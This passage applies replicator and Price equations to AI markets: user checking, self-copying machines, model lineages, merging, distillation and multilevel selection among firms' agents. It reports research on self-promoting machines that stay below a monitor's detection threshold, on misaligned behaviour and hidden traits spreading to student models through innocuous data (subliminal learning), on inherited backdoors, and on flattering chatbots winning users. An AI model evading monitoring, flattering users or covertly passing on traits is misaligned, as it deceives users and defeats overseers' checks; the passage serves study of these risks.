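In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir and colleagues give users five strategies. Two are simple: always adopt the system, or never do. A third adopts at first, checks in every round and stops using a system that proves unsafe. The other two also start by checking every round, but check only occasionally after a run of safe results or a run of unsafe ones. Users and creators each follow a replicator equation. If a share *α* of creators build safe systems, then

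d*α*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *α*)(*f*_safe − *f*_unsafe),

where the two payoffs depend on what users are doing. The users' payoffs depend in turn on *α*.

The paper's simulations use a game of ten rounds. In each round, a user gains 4 from adopting a safe system and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. A creator gains 4 when a user adopts its system, loses 0.5 if it makes the system safe, and is penalized 0.1 if a user adopts an unsafe one. With users who always adopt, safe creators earn 3.5 a round and unsafe creators earn 3.9. With users who always check, unsafe creators lose their users after the first round and average 0.39 a round. In a population of only these two types of user, safe creators earn more than unsafe ones when more than about 11 percent of users check.

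But those checkers may not last. Checking helps only when the creator is unsafe. It then avoids a loss of 0.8 in nine rounds out of ten, or 0.72 a round on average, compared with always adopting. If a check costs 0.1, checking is worthwhile when more than 14 percent of creators are unsafe. If it costs 0.5, the threshold is 69 percent, and if it costs 1, checking is never better than always adopting.

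The simulations with all five strategies follow this pattern. When the cost of checking was low, creators became safe. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled. Users checked less once systems were safe, unsafe systems returned, and users checked more again. At a cost of 1, most users trusted AI blindly until creators exploited them, and then stopped using it. The penalty in these runs was smaller than the cost of safety, so creators had a reason to be safe only while enough users were checking.

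Bashir and colleagues also replaced imitation with trial-and-error learning by users and creators. Safe creators then persisted at higher checking costs. Some checkers remained in the population because learners occasionally tried other strategies, whereas imitation tends to eliminate checkers when they seem unnecessary. With frequent experimentation, 56 percent of creators were still safe when a check cost 2.

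Selection can also change who the users are. In Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, groups of users grow if a system serves them accurately and shrink if it does not. Let *p*ₖ be group *k*'s share of users. The group's fitness is its expected accuracy,

*F*ₖ(*p*) = E[accₖ(*h*)],

where *h* is the classifier that a learning algorithm produces from the current mix of users. If the developer trains the classifier only once, the group with the highest accuracy eventually takes over. Suppose accuracy is 90 percent for one group and 80 percent for another of equal size. Average accuracy is 85 percent, and it rises to 88 percent if the second group shrinks to a fifth of all users. The system appears to improve, although it has not changed and has lost the people it served badly.

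Retraining does not necessarily solve this. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if the developer always deploys the most accurate classifier for the current users, only single-group populations are stable. For any fixed classifier, average accuracy is linear in the groups' shares. The best available classifier's accuracy is the highest of these lines at each mix of users. This gives a curve that bends upwards, so its peaks are at the ends, where one group has all the users. A mixed population may be an equilibrium, but if one group grows slightly, retraining favours that group and makes it grow further.

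Real training is imperfect, and this can help groups coexist. In one experiment, one group consisted mostly of even handwritten digits and the other mostly of odd ones, and some of the labels were wrong. A neural network that largely memorised its training data produced a stable mixture. In another experiment, the groups were ordinary photographs and their mirror images. The mixture was unstable, even though the network was 93.5 percent accurate on an equal mixture and 92.6 percent accurate when either group had taken over. The researchers stabilised it by training as if the smaller group were the larger one. For example, if a group had 60 percent of users and the target was 50, they weighted it as though it had 40.

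These experiments simulated the groups' growth and decline, which depended only on accuracy. Real users may stay with an inaccurate system because they have no alternative. Still, a firm that measures satisfaction only among its current customers could easily mistake the departure of dissatisfied people for progress.

### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines when a market removes AI systems that promote their own spread at customers' expense. The market might be expected to do so because customers would pay less for such systems. In the model, firms buy machines and electricity, and each machine's software devotes the first *h* units of its output to copies of itself and the rest to goods for people. In the efficient equilibrium, *h* is 1, so each machine replaces itself once. Ely and Szentes ask whether the market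 can stop a few altered machines, with *h* slightly above 1, from spreading.

If buyers can read the software, prices exist at which copies of altered machines are worth nothing, so firms give those machines too little electricity to spread. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, altered ones receive as much electricity as the rest and outgrow them. In the only stable equilibrium, machines then produce only more machines and people consume nothing.

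In the intermediate case, buyers see how many copies a machine made, plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. A reading above 1 + *a* exposes an altered machine. Even if the market destroyed all the copies whenever this happened, altered machines would still spread if

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) > 1,

where *G*(*z*) is the probability that the error is at most *z*. The left side is the number of copies multiplied by the chance of escaping detection.

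Suppose *a* is 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer towards both limits (a triangular distribution). A machine that makes 1 percent more copies has a 0.5 percent chance of exposure, which gives 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005, so it spreads. One that makes 5 percent more has a 12.5 percent chance, which gives 1.05 × 0.875 ≈ 0.92, so strict enforcement would stop it. Ely and Szentes prove that some sufficiently small alteration always spreads, however precise the monitoring, and that the equilibrium without consumption is again the only stable one.

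The proof of this conclusion requires the probability of an error to fall smoothly as the error gets larger. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1 percent more copies would have a 5 percent chance of exposure and a score of 0.96, so the argument would fail. Buyers in the model judge each machine by a single reading, but copies of a real AI model share the same weights, so real buyers could pool thousands of observations and detect much smaller differences. The machines in the model also copy their own software onto new hardware, whereas people still make most decisions about which AI models to copy. The model is therefore better evidence that prices alone may fail to contain self-promoting systems than that the extreme outcome is likely.

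### Markets with an optimiser

Competition can also make users worse off when somebody is deliberately choosing the outcome. In Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), *Market Games for Generative Models*, platforms select models from a common pool and users go to the platform that suits them best. Each platform calculates which model would earn it the most, given what its rivals offer:

*f*ᵢ* = arg max *U*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ; *f*₋ᵢ*).

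Here *f*ᵢ denotes platform *i*'s model, *f*₋ᵢ its rivals' models, and *U*ᵢ the share of users the platform attracts, weighted by how well its model serves them.

In one example there are two platforms and two equally large groups of users, who value the models as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With only the first two models available, one platform offers model 1 and attracts group A, while the other offers model 2 and attracts group B. Average user welfare is 0.85. When model 3 becomes available, the first platform switches to it because group A likes it slightly better, and welfare rises to 0.855. The second platform earns 0.40 from group B but would earn 0.42 by switching to model 3 and splitting all the users with the first platform, so it switches too, and welfare falls to 0.84.

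The second platform's switch resembles a company's switch to a grabbing agent, since it benefits the platform but leaves users worse off on average. But each platform has an objective and works out its best move, so this is not blind selection. A platform can adopt a model that nobody has used before, which cannot happen under the replicator equation because a share of zero stays at zero. A regulator could change a platform's decision by changing what the platform earns from each model. If users merely copy successful peers, a regulator would have to change which choices succeed or what users can see of one another's results.

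## The Price equation and what fine-tuned variants inherit

The replicator equation tracks how many users each chatbot has but treats the chatbot's behaviour as fixed. In practice, providers update their models and developers alter the ones they copy. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that also accounts for such changes. It splits any change in a trait's average into a selection part, which arises because some variants spread more than others, and a transmission part, which arises because copies differ from their parents.

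### Deriving the equation

Suppose variant *i* has share *x*ᵢ, fitness *w*ᵢ and trait value *z*ᵢ, such as its rate of agreeing with users who are wrong. One period later, its copies have an average trait value of *z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ and make up *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/*w̄* of the population. Writing E for an average over the old population, weighted by share, the new mean of the trait is

*z̄*′ = E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) / *w̄* = E(*wz*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

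The covariance of fitness and trait, Cov(*w*, *z*), equals E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*. Subtracting the old mean *z̄* from both sides therefore gives the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The first term, selection, is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to grow faster. The second term, transmission, is the average change in the trait between parent and copy. Fast-growing variants count for more in this average because they leave more copies.

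Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the labels always refer to ancestors. Copies of chatbot C count as C's descendants even if an update has made them behave like A. If a copy has two parents, each parent is credited with a fraction of it. A model trained from scratch has no parent. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, notes that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith added a third term to the equation for such cases.

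Now give the three chatbots different rates of flattery, and suppose each provider releases an update that cuts its chatbot's rate by 0.01.

| Chatbot | Share | Growth factor | Flattery rate | Share a month later | Rate after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 58.0% | 0.09 |
| B | 30% | 1.05 | 0.20 | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| C | 10% | 1.20 | 0.40 | 11.6% | 0.39 |

The mean rate starts at 0.160. The covariance is 0.0054, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 1.035 gives a selection term of 0.0052. Without updates, the mean would rise to about 0.165. The updates contribute −0.01, so it falls to about 0.155. Users are moving towards the chatbot that flatters most, but someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that users dislike flattery.

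If only A's provider cut its rate by 0.01, the transmission term would be −0.0058, enough to cancel selection. C's provider would have to cut its rate by 0.045 to cancel selection, because C has far fewer users.

The balance also shifts over time. If growth factors stay constant and every provider keeps cutting by 0.01 a month, the mean falls to 0.137 after nine months and then stops falling. By then C has a third of the users, and the selection term has almost doubled, to 0.010.

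### When mean fitness rises

Fitness can itself be the trait. If every variant's fitness stays the same from one period to the next, the transmission term is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄*.

This is a version of what the statistician Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. Variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls. For the three chatbots, a variance of 0.0035 accounts for the first month's rise in mean fitness.

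According to LaGatta, Price thought that biologists had misunderstood the theorem because they took it to describe the total change in fitness. Fisher had meant only the part due to selection. The total can fall if copies are less fit than their parents, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows that the fittest variant may then lose. In one of the biological models that Harris reviews, copies vary at random around their parents in *d* traits, and fitness declines with distance from a peak of height *f*_max. The long-run growth factor is

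*λ* = *f*_max × (2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*)))^(*d*/2),

where *ν* compares the size of copying errors with the width of the peak (both squared). Suppose two system prompts each depend on ten traits. One is delicate, with *ν* = 0.1, and the other is robust, with *ν* = 0.01. Careless rewriting leaves the delicate prompt's lineage with 21 percent of its peak growth factor and the robust prompt's lineage with 61 percent. The robust one wins even if its peak is only 40 percent as high. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

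Mean fitness can also fall when copies are exact, as it did among the restrained and grabbing agents. When 90 percent are restrained, selection alone raises the average payoff by 0.09 a month, which is the variance of the payoffs. But as grabbing spreads, every agent's payoff falls by 0.18 a month, so the average falls by 0.09 a month overall. The 0.18 fall belongs to the second term of the Price equation, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

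### How researchers build family trees

Measuring transmission requires knowing which model descends from which. On Hugging Face, developers can tag a model with its parent and the method they used to derive it. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 descendants over several generations. Of its eighteen children, thirteen are quantizations and five are fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes have children.

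Some families are nearly forty generations deep, but most people use models near the root. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with two or more rounds of derivation receive 7 percent of Hugging Face downloads. The first round of copying therefore probably matters more than the tenth for the behaviour users encounter.

The tags are optional, and nobody checks them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) therefore infers descent from the models themselves. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and a model fine-tuned from it inherits some of this increase. The researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models and tried to reconstruct them without looking at the weights. They knew the root of each tree and the possible training tasks. Their main method found the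 right parent for 74 percent of models with the original training examples and 56 percent with only fresh examples of the same tasks. Guessing would have found at most 17 percent.

Ogawa and colleagues also found that in 22 of 24 cases, models fine-tuned a second time still assigned a higher probability to the examples their parent had trained on. On fresh examples of the parent's task, they did so in only 46 percent of cases, which is about chance. In these small models, at least, memory of particular examples passed to the next generation more reliably than a general fit to the task.

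Shared mistakes are another sign of descent, and they are visible even when a company keeps its weights private. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the wrong answers that models give to obscure factual questions. Successive versions of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 share enough errors to suggest that their makers kept training the same base model. Such comparisons help researchers decide whether a new release is a modified descendant, whose changes belong in the transmission term, or a model trained from scratch.

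### How alike parents and offspring are

A fine-tuned model inherits much that its developer did not choose. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists factual knowledge, the tokenizer, cultural associations, hidden content such as memorised data or backdoors, and the base model's licence obligations. According to the paper, fine-tuning mostly teaches format and changes only a small fraction of the information in the weights.

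Some evidence suggests that models in the same family behave alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examined how often models refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. Both rates varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them, even across generations and sizes, but the difference was not statistically significant because there were so few generations per family. Companies also tend to repeat their own safety training, so successive releases may resemble each other because of the company's methods as well as inherited weights.

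Heavy fine-tuning can hide which model a variant came from while leaving its broader family recognizable. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared sets of pictures from descendants of the image generator Stable Diffusion with pictures from four base models. Every set from a descendant of version 1 or 2 most resembled one of those two versions. But among fine-tunes that gave version 1.5 a strong new style, and a merge of such fine-tunes, 359 of 360 sets resembled version 2.1 instead of 1.5.

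### Traits that drift in one direction

Copying errors on Hugging Face do not cancel out in the average, as random errors largely would. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child had different licences in 15 percent of about 320,000 links and different tasks, such as translation or text generation, in 23 percent. They then looked for the ordering of licences that best fitted the changes. It runs broadly from restrictive and commercial licences to permissive ones, and 84 percent of the changes followed it, compared with about half if the changes were random. For tasks, 95 percent of changes followed a single ordering.

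The licence changes are surprising because a base model's licence legally binds the models derived from it, so some of the changes may breach the original terms. Base models also often list many languages, while derived models list fewer and increasingly only English. Model cards, the documents that describe a model, get shorter, and about 30 percent of derived models' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated".

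These are transmission effects, because each comparison pairs a parent with its own child. Averaging over all parent-child links counts a parent once for every child, which gives it the same weight as in the second term of the Price equation. The figures may still include some selection, since developers can make several fine-tunes and publish only the best.

The model cards allow a rough estimate of both terms. A child's card is about half as long as its parent's, or about 5,000 characters shorter, so the average parent's card, counted once per child, has about 10,000 characters. The average for all models with cards is about 3,600. Models with long cards therefore have more children, so the selection term is roughly +6,000 characters, and the transmission term is about −5,000. Short cards are common because people who adapt a model write less, not because poorly documented models attract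 more developers.

This calculation treats a single snapshot as a generation of parents, so the numbers are only indicative. It also does not show that good documentation causes people to build on a model, because large companies write long model cards and developers may choose those companies' models for other reasons.

### Inheritance from several parents

Merging combines two or more trained models, usually by averaging their weights. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer than other kinds of descent, but they change how inheritance works. If a merge always had the average of its parents' traits, combining a model that flatters 20 percent of the time with one that flatters 40 percent would produce a model that flatters 30 percent of the time. The increase relative to one parent cancels the decrease relative to the other, so transmission leaves the population's mean unchanged.

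Merging does reduce variation, however. If every model merged with a random partner, the variance would halve in each generation, and selection would soon have little variation to act on. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this problem as an objection to Darwin's theory, when many people thought that offspring were blends of their parents. Gilestro (2026) argues in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that the problem applies to model merging, because averaging *N* parents shrinks a change found in only one of them to 1/*N* of its size.

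But behaviour does not depend on weights in a simple way, so a merge can outperform all of its parents. Gilestro trained three adapters for a small language model, each on one kind of puzzle. Across all three kinds, the best adapter scored 59 percent, while a merge that dropped conflicting changes scored 65 percent. On harder tasks with a larger model, the merge lost this advantage. Plain averaging and the best single adapter both scored 41 percent, while a system that kept the adapters separate and sent each question to the right one scored 50 percent. Dilution lowers performance most when the specialists have skills that the base model lacks.

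Repeated merging can destroy skills. Gilestro followed three lineages for six generations, with each lineage learning one new task per generation. Lineages that never merged ended with an average accuracy of 80 percent. When every lineage had to merge with another in each generation, accuracy fell from 65 to 27 percent. Merging with an ancestor from three generations earlier gave 66 percent.

One possible cause of the collapse was that some tasks required conflicting answer formats, such as "yes/no" and "1/2". But when Gilestro introduced the conflict earlier or later, the timing of the collapse barely changed. The collapse could still be due to the age of the adapters or the number of skills they held, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

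### Inheritance through training data

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, so traits can pass between models through data. If each generation learns only from the previous generation's outputs, rare traits disappear through drift. Gilestro trained an image generator on thirty kinds of handwritten digit and then trained each new generator on its predecessor's pictures. After fifteen generations, only one kind was left.

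Adding real data prevents this, and the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training set. In Gilestro's mathematical model, if *m* real examples enter each generation and make up a small part of the data, diversity settles at about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of its original level. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95 percent, however large the training set. A particular rare skill is much harder to protect. If it appears in one example in 10,000, adding 10,000 real examples per generation gives only a 63 percent chance of including it each time. Trained networks also differ from the model. The image generator needed about 10 percent real data to keep all thirty kinds of digit.

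Students can also pick up habits unrelated to doing the task well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, compared how customer-service agents use tools, focusing on optional steps such as looking up a customer by email when a name would do. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing such work. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not its teacher, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. The student had therefore moved towards its teacher's style, not just towards that of a typical competent agent.

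Yang and colleagues found that, among other companies' models already on the market, Kimi K2's thinking version was the closest to Claude. It scored 82.7 percent, almost matching the 83.0 percent scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.1. Distillation would explain this similarity, but the comparison does not prove that it happened.

A student model can also acquire traits that nobody can see in the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a correctly formatted number and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

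Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A student trained on number sequences from this model gave such answers about 10 percent of the time. A student trained on its correct solutions to school mathematics problems did so about 8 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of normal teachers.

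The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model. The researchers prove that if both start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data does not move it against the teacher's step, and usually moves it partly in the same direction. Hidden traits seem to stay mostly within a model family, while tool-use habits can pass from Claude to Qwen because they are visible in the examples.

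Later work suggests that the hidden route is less reliable than it first appeared. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer in open models depended on the prompt and the size of the adapter, and vanished when they trained all the weights. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers under the system prompt used in training but in 13 percent with no system prompt, compared with 9 percent before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only with small adapters. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the GPT results have the same limits.

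The effect also varies by model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues saw traits appear and then fade during training. Keeping the student close to its base model early in training greatly reduced the transfer and preserved most of the student's progress on the intended task.

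How much a hidden trait matters to a lineage depends on whether it survives several rounds of distillation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that research on subliminal learning has focused on a single round. A trait that fades by half each round would matter much less than one that passes on intact.

Distillation also makes it harder to say what counts as selection. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training a Llama model on R1's outputs. If Llama is the parent, the habits the new model acquired from R1 are a change in transmission. If R1 is the parent, the same habits are faithful inheritance, and their spread counts as R1's reproductive success. The total change is the same either way, but an analyst has to choose a rule for assigning parents before dividing that change into selection and transmission.

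### What the equation can and cannot tell an observer

The main objection to the Price equation is that it is true by definition. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology and warn that people who use it can wrongly think they have built a model. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you win by scoring one more goal than the opponent.

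The critics are right that the Price equation cannot make forecasts by itself. The first month's covariance for the three chatbots is not enough to predict that selection will be almost twice as strong nine months later. That result came from assuming constant growth factors and applying the replicator equation. A forecast also needs a model of inheritance, which for AI means predicting what providers will change in their next updates.

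Frank accepts that the equation is an identity but argues that it is still useful. Many useful mathematical tools rewrite a quantity in a form that is easier to analyse, and any other exact description would need the same extra assumptions to make predictions. Price intended the equation mainly for building theories and clarifying ideas, and less for numerical calculation. It has since served as a basis for theories of selection between groups, and Frank has extended it to learning algorithms.

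The Price equation is useful for studying AI markets because it shows what to measure. Testing only the models now on sale gives the total change in flattery. Separating selection from transmission also requires each variant's share at both dates, a record of which version replaced which, and the same test run on the old and new versions. The old flattery rates combined with the new shares give the effect of selection, and the rest of the change is transmission. This separation is impossible if companies withdraw old models before anyone tests them.

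The distinction affects what to expect next. Suppose average flattery falls from 0.160 to 0.155 in two markets. In the first, users are moving towards flattering chatbots, but providers are retraining the chatbots to flatter less. In the second, providers have changed nothing, and users are leaving flattering chatbots. If the retraining stops, average flattery will start to rise in the first market. In the second, it will keep falling as long as users' preferences stay the same.

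## Selection within and between groups

A trait can become rarer inside every firm and still become more common overall. This can happen when the trait puts an agent at a disadvantage within its firm but helps the firm as a whole. The Price equation can measure both effects if we treat each firm as a variant.

### The two-level Price equation

Suppose several firms run AI agents. Firm *k* has an average trait value *Z*ₖ, which changes by Δ*Z*ₖ in one period, while its number of agents grows by a factor *W*ₖ. Putting firms in the place of variants gives

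Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*ₖ, *Z*ₖ)/*w̄* + E(*W*ₖΔ*Z*ₖ)/*w̄*.

Each firm is weighted by its share of all agents, and *w̄* is the growth factor of the whole population. The first term is selection between groups, which is positive if firms with more of the trait tend to grow faster. The second term is the average change within groups.

If copying leaves each agent unchanged, a firm's average trait value can change only because some of its agents multiply faster than others. The one-level equation then applies inside the firm, so *W*ₖΔ*Z*ₖ equals the covariance of growth and trait among that firm's agents. Repeating this step adds more levels, such as firms within countries. In the 1970s, the biologist William Hamilton developed this approach from Price's work, and Frank traces essentially all modern discussion of group selection to it.

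Suppose some agents check their work carefully and others don't. Checking takes time, so each firm copies its careful agents at a slightly lower rate than its careless ones. But customers trust firms with many careful agents, so those firms grow faster. In firm 1, the number of careful agents is multiplied by 1.5 and the number of careless agents by 1.6. In firm 2, the factors are 0.9 and 1.0.

| | Careful agents | Careless agents | Careful share |
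|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 80 → 120 | 20 → 32 | 80% → 78.9% |
| Firm 2 | 20 → 18 | 80 → 80 | 20% → 18.4% |
| Both firms | 100 → 138 | 100 → 112 | 50% → 55.2% |

Careful agents lose share in both firms but gain 5.2 points overall. The growth factor is 1.52 for firm 1 and 0.98 for firm 2, with a mean of 1.25. The covariance between the firms' growth factors and their careful shares is 0.081, and dividing by the mean growth factor gives a between-group part of +6.5 points. Within each firm the covariance is −0.016, and the same division gives a within-group part of −1.3 points.

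Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in bacteria. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues, 2019) reviews work on cells that release iron-gathering molecules. Making the molecules slows a cell's growth, but neighbouring cells can use them too. The producers' share falls within every colony, yet their share of the whole population can rise for a time because colonies with many producers grow more.

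### Why the gain reverses

In the example, a careful agent's growth factor is 0.7 plus the share of careful agents in its firm, and a careless agent's is 0.8 plus the same share. Being careful therefore lowers an agent's growth factor by 0.1, while a higher share of careful agents raises the factor for everyone in the firm. If these formulas continue to hold and the firms never split, merge or exchange agents, the careful agents' gain is temporary.

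| Period | Careful in firm 1 | Careful in firm 2 | Firm 1's share of all agents | Careful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 18.4% | 60.8% | 55.2% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 15.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| 7 | 71.6% | 10.3% | 96.2% | 69.3% |
| 20 | 49.3% | 2.2% | almost 100% | 49.3% |

By period 7, firm 1 has nearly all the agents, so competition between firms can hardly change the total after that. But careless agents are still gaining inside firm 1, and by period 20 careful agents are in the minority. After period 34, firm 1 starts to shrink because so few of its agents are careful.

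The turning point depends on how much firms differ. Let *r* be the fraction of the trait's total variance that lies between firms, so that *r* is 0 if all firms have the same mix and 1 if each firm has only one kind of agent. Under the growth rule above, the change in the overall careful share is

Δ*z̄* = *V*(*r* − 0.1)/*w̄*,

where *V* is the total variance. Careful agents gain overall as long as *r* is above 0.1. It starts at 0.36 and has fallen to 0.065 by period 7.

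Lasting cooperation therefore requires something that keeps recreating differences between groups. Swapping a few agents at random between large firms would make the firms more alike. Splitting the firms into small teams would help, because small random samples vary a lot. For teams of *n* members drawn at random, *r* averages 1/*n*, so careful agents gain if teams have fewer than ten members and regroup every period. Founding each firm with copies of a single agent would raise *r* to 1. Many AI applications come close to this because they rely on a single model.

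### Group selection, kin selection or neither?

The same result follows from kin selection, a theory that explains why animals help relatives. In Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if

*rb* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to others, *c* is the cost to the helper and *r* is their relatedness. In the two-firm example, *b* is 1, *c* is 0.1 and *r* is initially 0.36, so the condition holds. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, shows that relatedness in this rule is the same quantity as the fraction of variance between groups. Whether biologists speak of group or kin selection, they are describing the same change.

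Relatedness here measures how much more alike two members of a group are than two random members of the population, so it does not require a family tree. Agents with the same model and prompt are therefore close relatives for traits that depend on the model or prompt, even in different firms. Frank finds kin selection easier to use when individuals interact with different partners for different purposes and no single division into groups fits.

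Neither description explains what keeps similar agents together, and Cremer and colleagues criticise both frameworks for this. They also warn against treating the quantities in Hamilton's rule as constants. In the two-firm example, someone who measured *r* once and assumed it would stay at 0.36 would predict that careful agents take over.

Another objection is that a group may succeed only because of its members' own advantages. Suppose careful agents grow by a factor of 1.2 and careless ones by 1.0 in both firms. Firm 1 grows faster because a larger share of its agents are careful. The careful share rises by 4.5 percentage points overall, and the two-level equation attributes 1.6 of them to selection between groups, even though an agent's firm has no effect on its growth.

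Contextual analysis, which *The role of the ecological scaffold* describes for microbes, can separate these cases. It estimates how an individual's growth depends on its own trait and on its group's average. In the original example, the effects are −0.1 for the agent's own care and +1 for the share of careful agents in its firm. In the by-product example, they are +0.2 and 0. With real firms, however, a third factor such as a large budget could produce both careful agents and fast growth, so the estimate would not prove that care causes the growth.

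In small random teams, agents can cooperate without any of them losing out overall. In a team of five, for example, one careful agent raises the careful share by a fifth, which adds 0.2 to its own growth, while being careful reduces that growth by only 0.1. The agent gains 0.1 overall, though its careless teammates gain more.

Selection at different levels can conflict only if a group's fitness is more than the total of its members' fitness. Warrell, Alesiani and colleagues (2024), in *Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad*, prove a version of this for populations with exact copying and any number of nested levels. When a group's fitness is the total of its members' fitness, selection never lowers expected average fitness at any level, but it sometimes does if groups also get a large enough bonus for having similar members.

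A real group effect does not make a firm well designed for its own survival. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* distinguishes group selection from group adaptation, which is a much stronger claim. In the two-firm example, competition between the firms favours care, but firm 1 still becomes steadily less careful.

### What could count as a group of AI systems

The two-level equation holds for any grouping, even one by the first letter of an agent's name. According to Frank, most possible groupings have no biological meaning, and people disagree about which ones do. A grouping is more useful if the members of each group affect one another's success and stay together for some time. Several groupings in AI markets might meet these conditions.

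| Group | Members | Why whole groups might grow or shrink | What makes groups more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm | The AI agents it runs | Profits, accidents and reputation | Firms buy the same models and copy prompts |
| An AI provider | Its models and their variants | Revenue and trust in the brand | Providers distil one another's models |
| A platform | Its users | The quality of what users share or make | People use several platforms |
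| A jurisdiction | The firms based there | Investment, laws and public trust | Firms operate across borders |

Members can also belong to several groups. An agent that runs on Claude in a French bank belongs to a provider, a firm and a jurisdiction, and a scandal in any of the three could affect how many copies it has next year. But if the provider's models run in every bank, the banks differ less in the models they use, and competition between them has less effect on the models' traits.

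### Growing groups and founding groups

Group selection has two senses, which biologists call MLS1 and MLS2. In MLS1, a group matters because it affects how many copies its members leave. In MLS2, a group's fitness is the number of new groups it founds. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* credits the distinction to John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler.

The two-firm example is group selection in the first sense, because it counts agents and neither firm founds another. Suppose one firm grows from 100 agents to 10,000, while a second stays at 100 but its staff leave to start five similar firms. The firm that grew does better in the first sense, but the other does better in the second because it gave rise to new firms. A study that counted only agents would miss the spread of the second firm's methods.

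Frank uses work by the biologist Leigh Van Valen to show how the second kind of selection can reach a balance. Asexual species arise repeatedly because they grow faster in the short term, but they are more likely to go extinct and less likely to give rise to new species. If *s* is the long-term advantage of sexual species and *μ* is the rate at which they give rise to asexual ones, the fraction of species that are asexual settles at about *μ*/*s*.

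The same formula can describe firms. Suppose the number of cautious firms grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the number of reckless ones, but 1 percent of cautious firms become reckless each year. About a fifth of firms then end up reckless. If 5 percent or more became reckless each year, cautious firms would eventually disappear despite founding more successors. Competition between firms can therefore preserve a trait only if firms keep it long enough to pass it on.

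### Few firms and slow turnover

Competition between firms is likely to be weak because there are few of them and they last a long time. According to *Ronald Fisher and group selection*, the statistician Ronald Fisher similarly thought that selection among species was relatively unimportant because few closely related species compete and a species lasts far longer than an individual.

Luck matters more when there are few groups to compare. With only two firms, the more careful one would grow faster half the time even if care had no effect on growth. This is a smaller problem for comparisons among the many firms that use agents than among the handful of companies that develop leading models. One developer's bad investment or legal trouble could change the average behaviour of AI more than a real advantage of caution would.

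Selection inside firms has more time to act when firms are replaced slowly. A badly run company can survive for years, whereas frontier models fall behind within weeks. In the two-firm example, competition between firms adds 6.5 points in the first period and selection inside them subtracts 1.3. The two effects would roughly cancel if firms replaced their agents about five times for every round of competition between firms.

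*Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) combines speed and strength in one number. In its model, whole groups copy themselves and replace other groups, while individuals replace one another within groups. The relative strength of competition between groups is

*λ* = Λ*w*_G/*w*_I,

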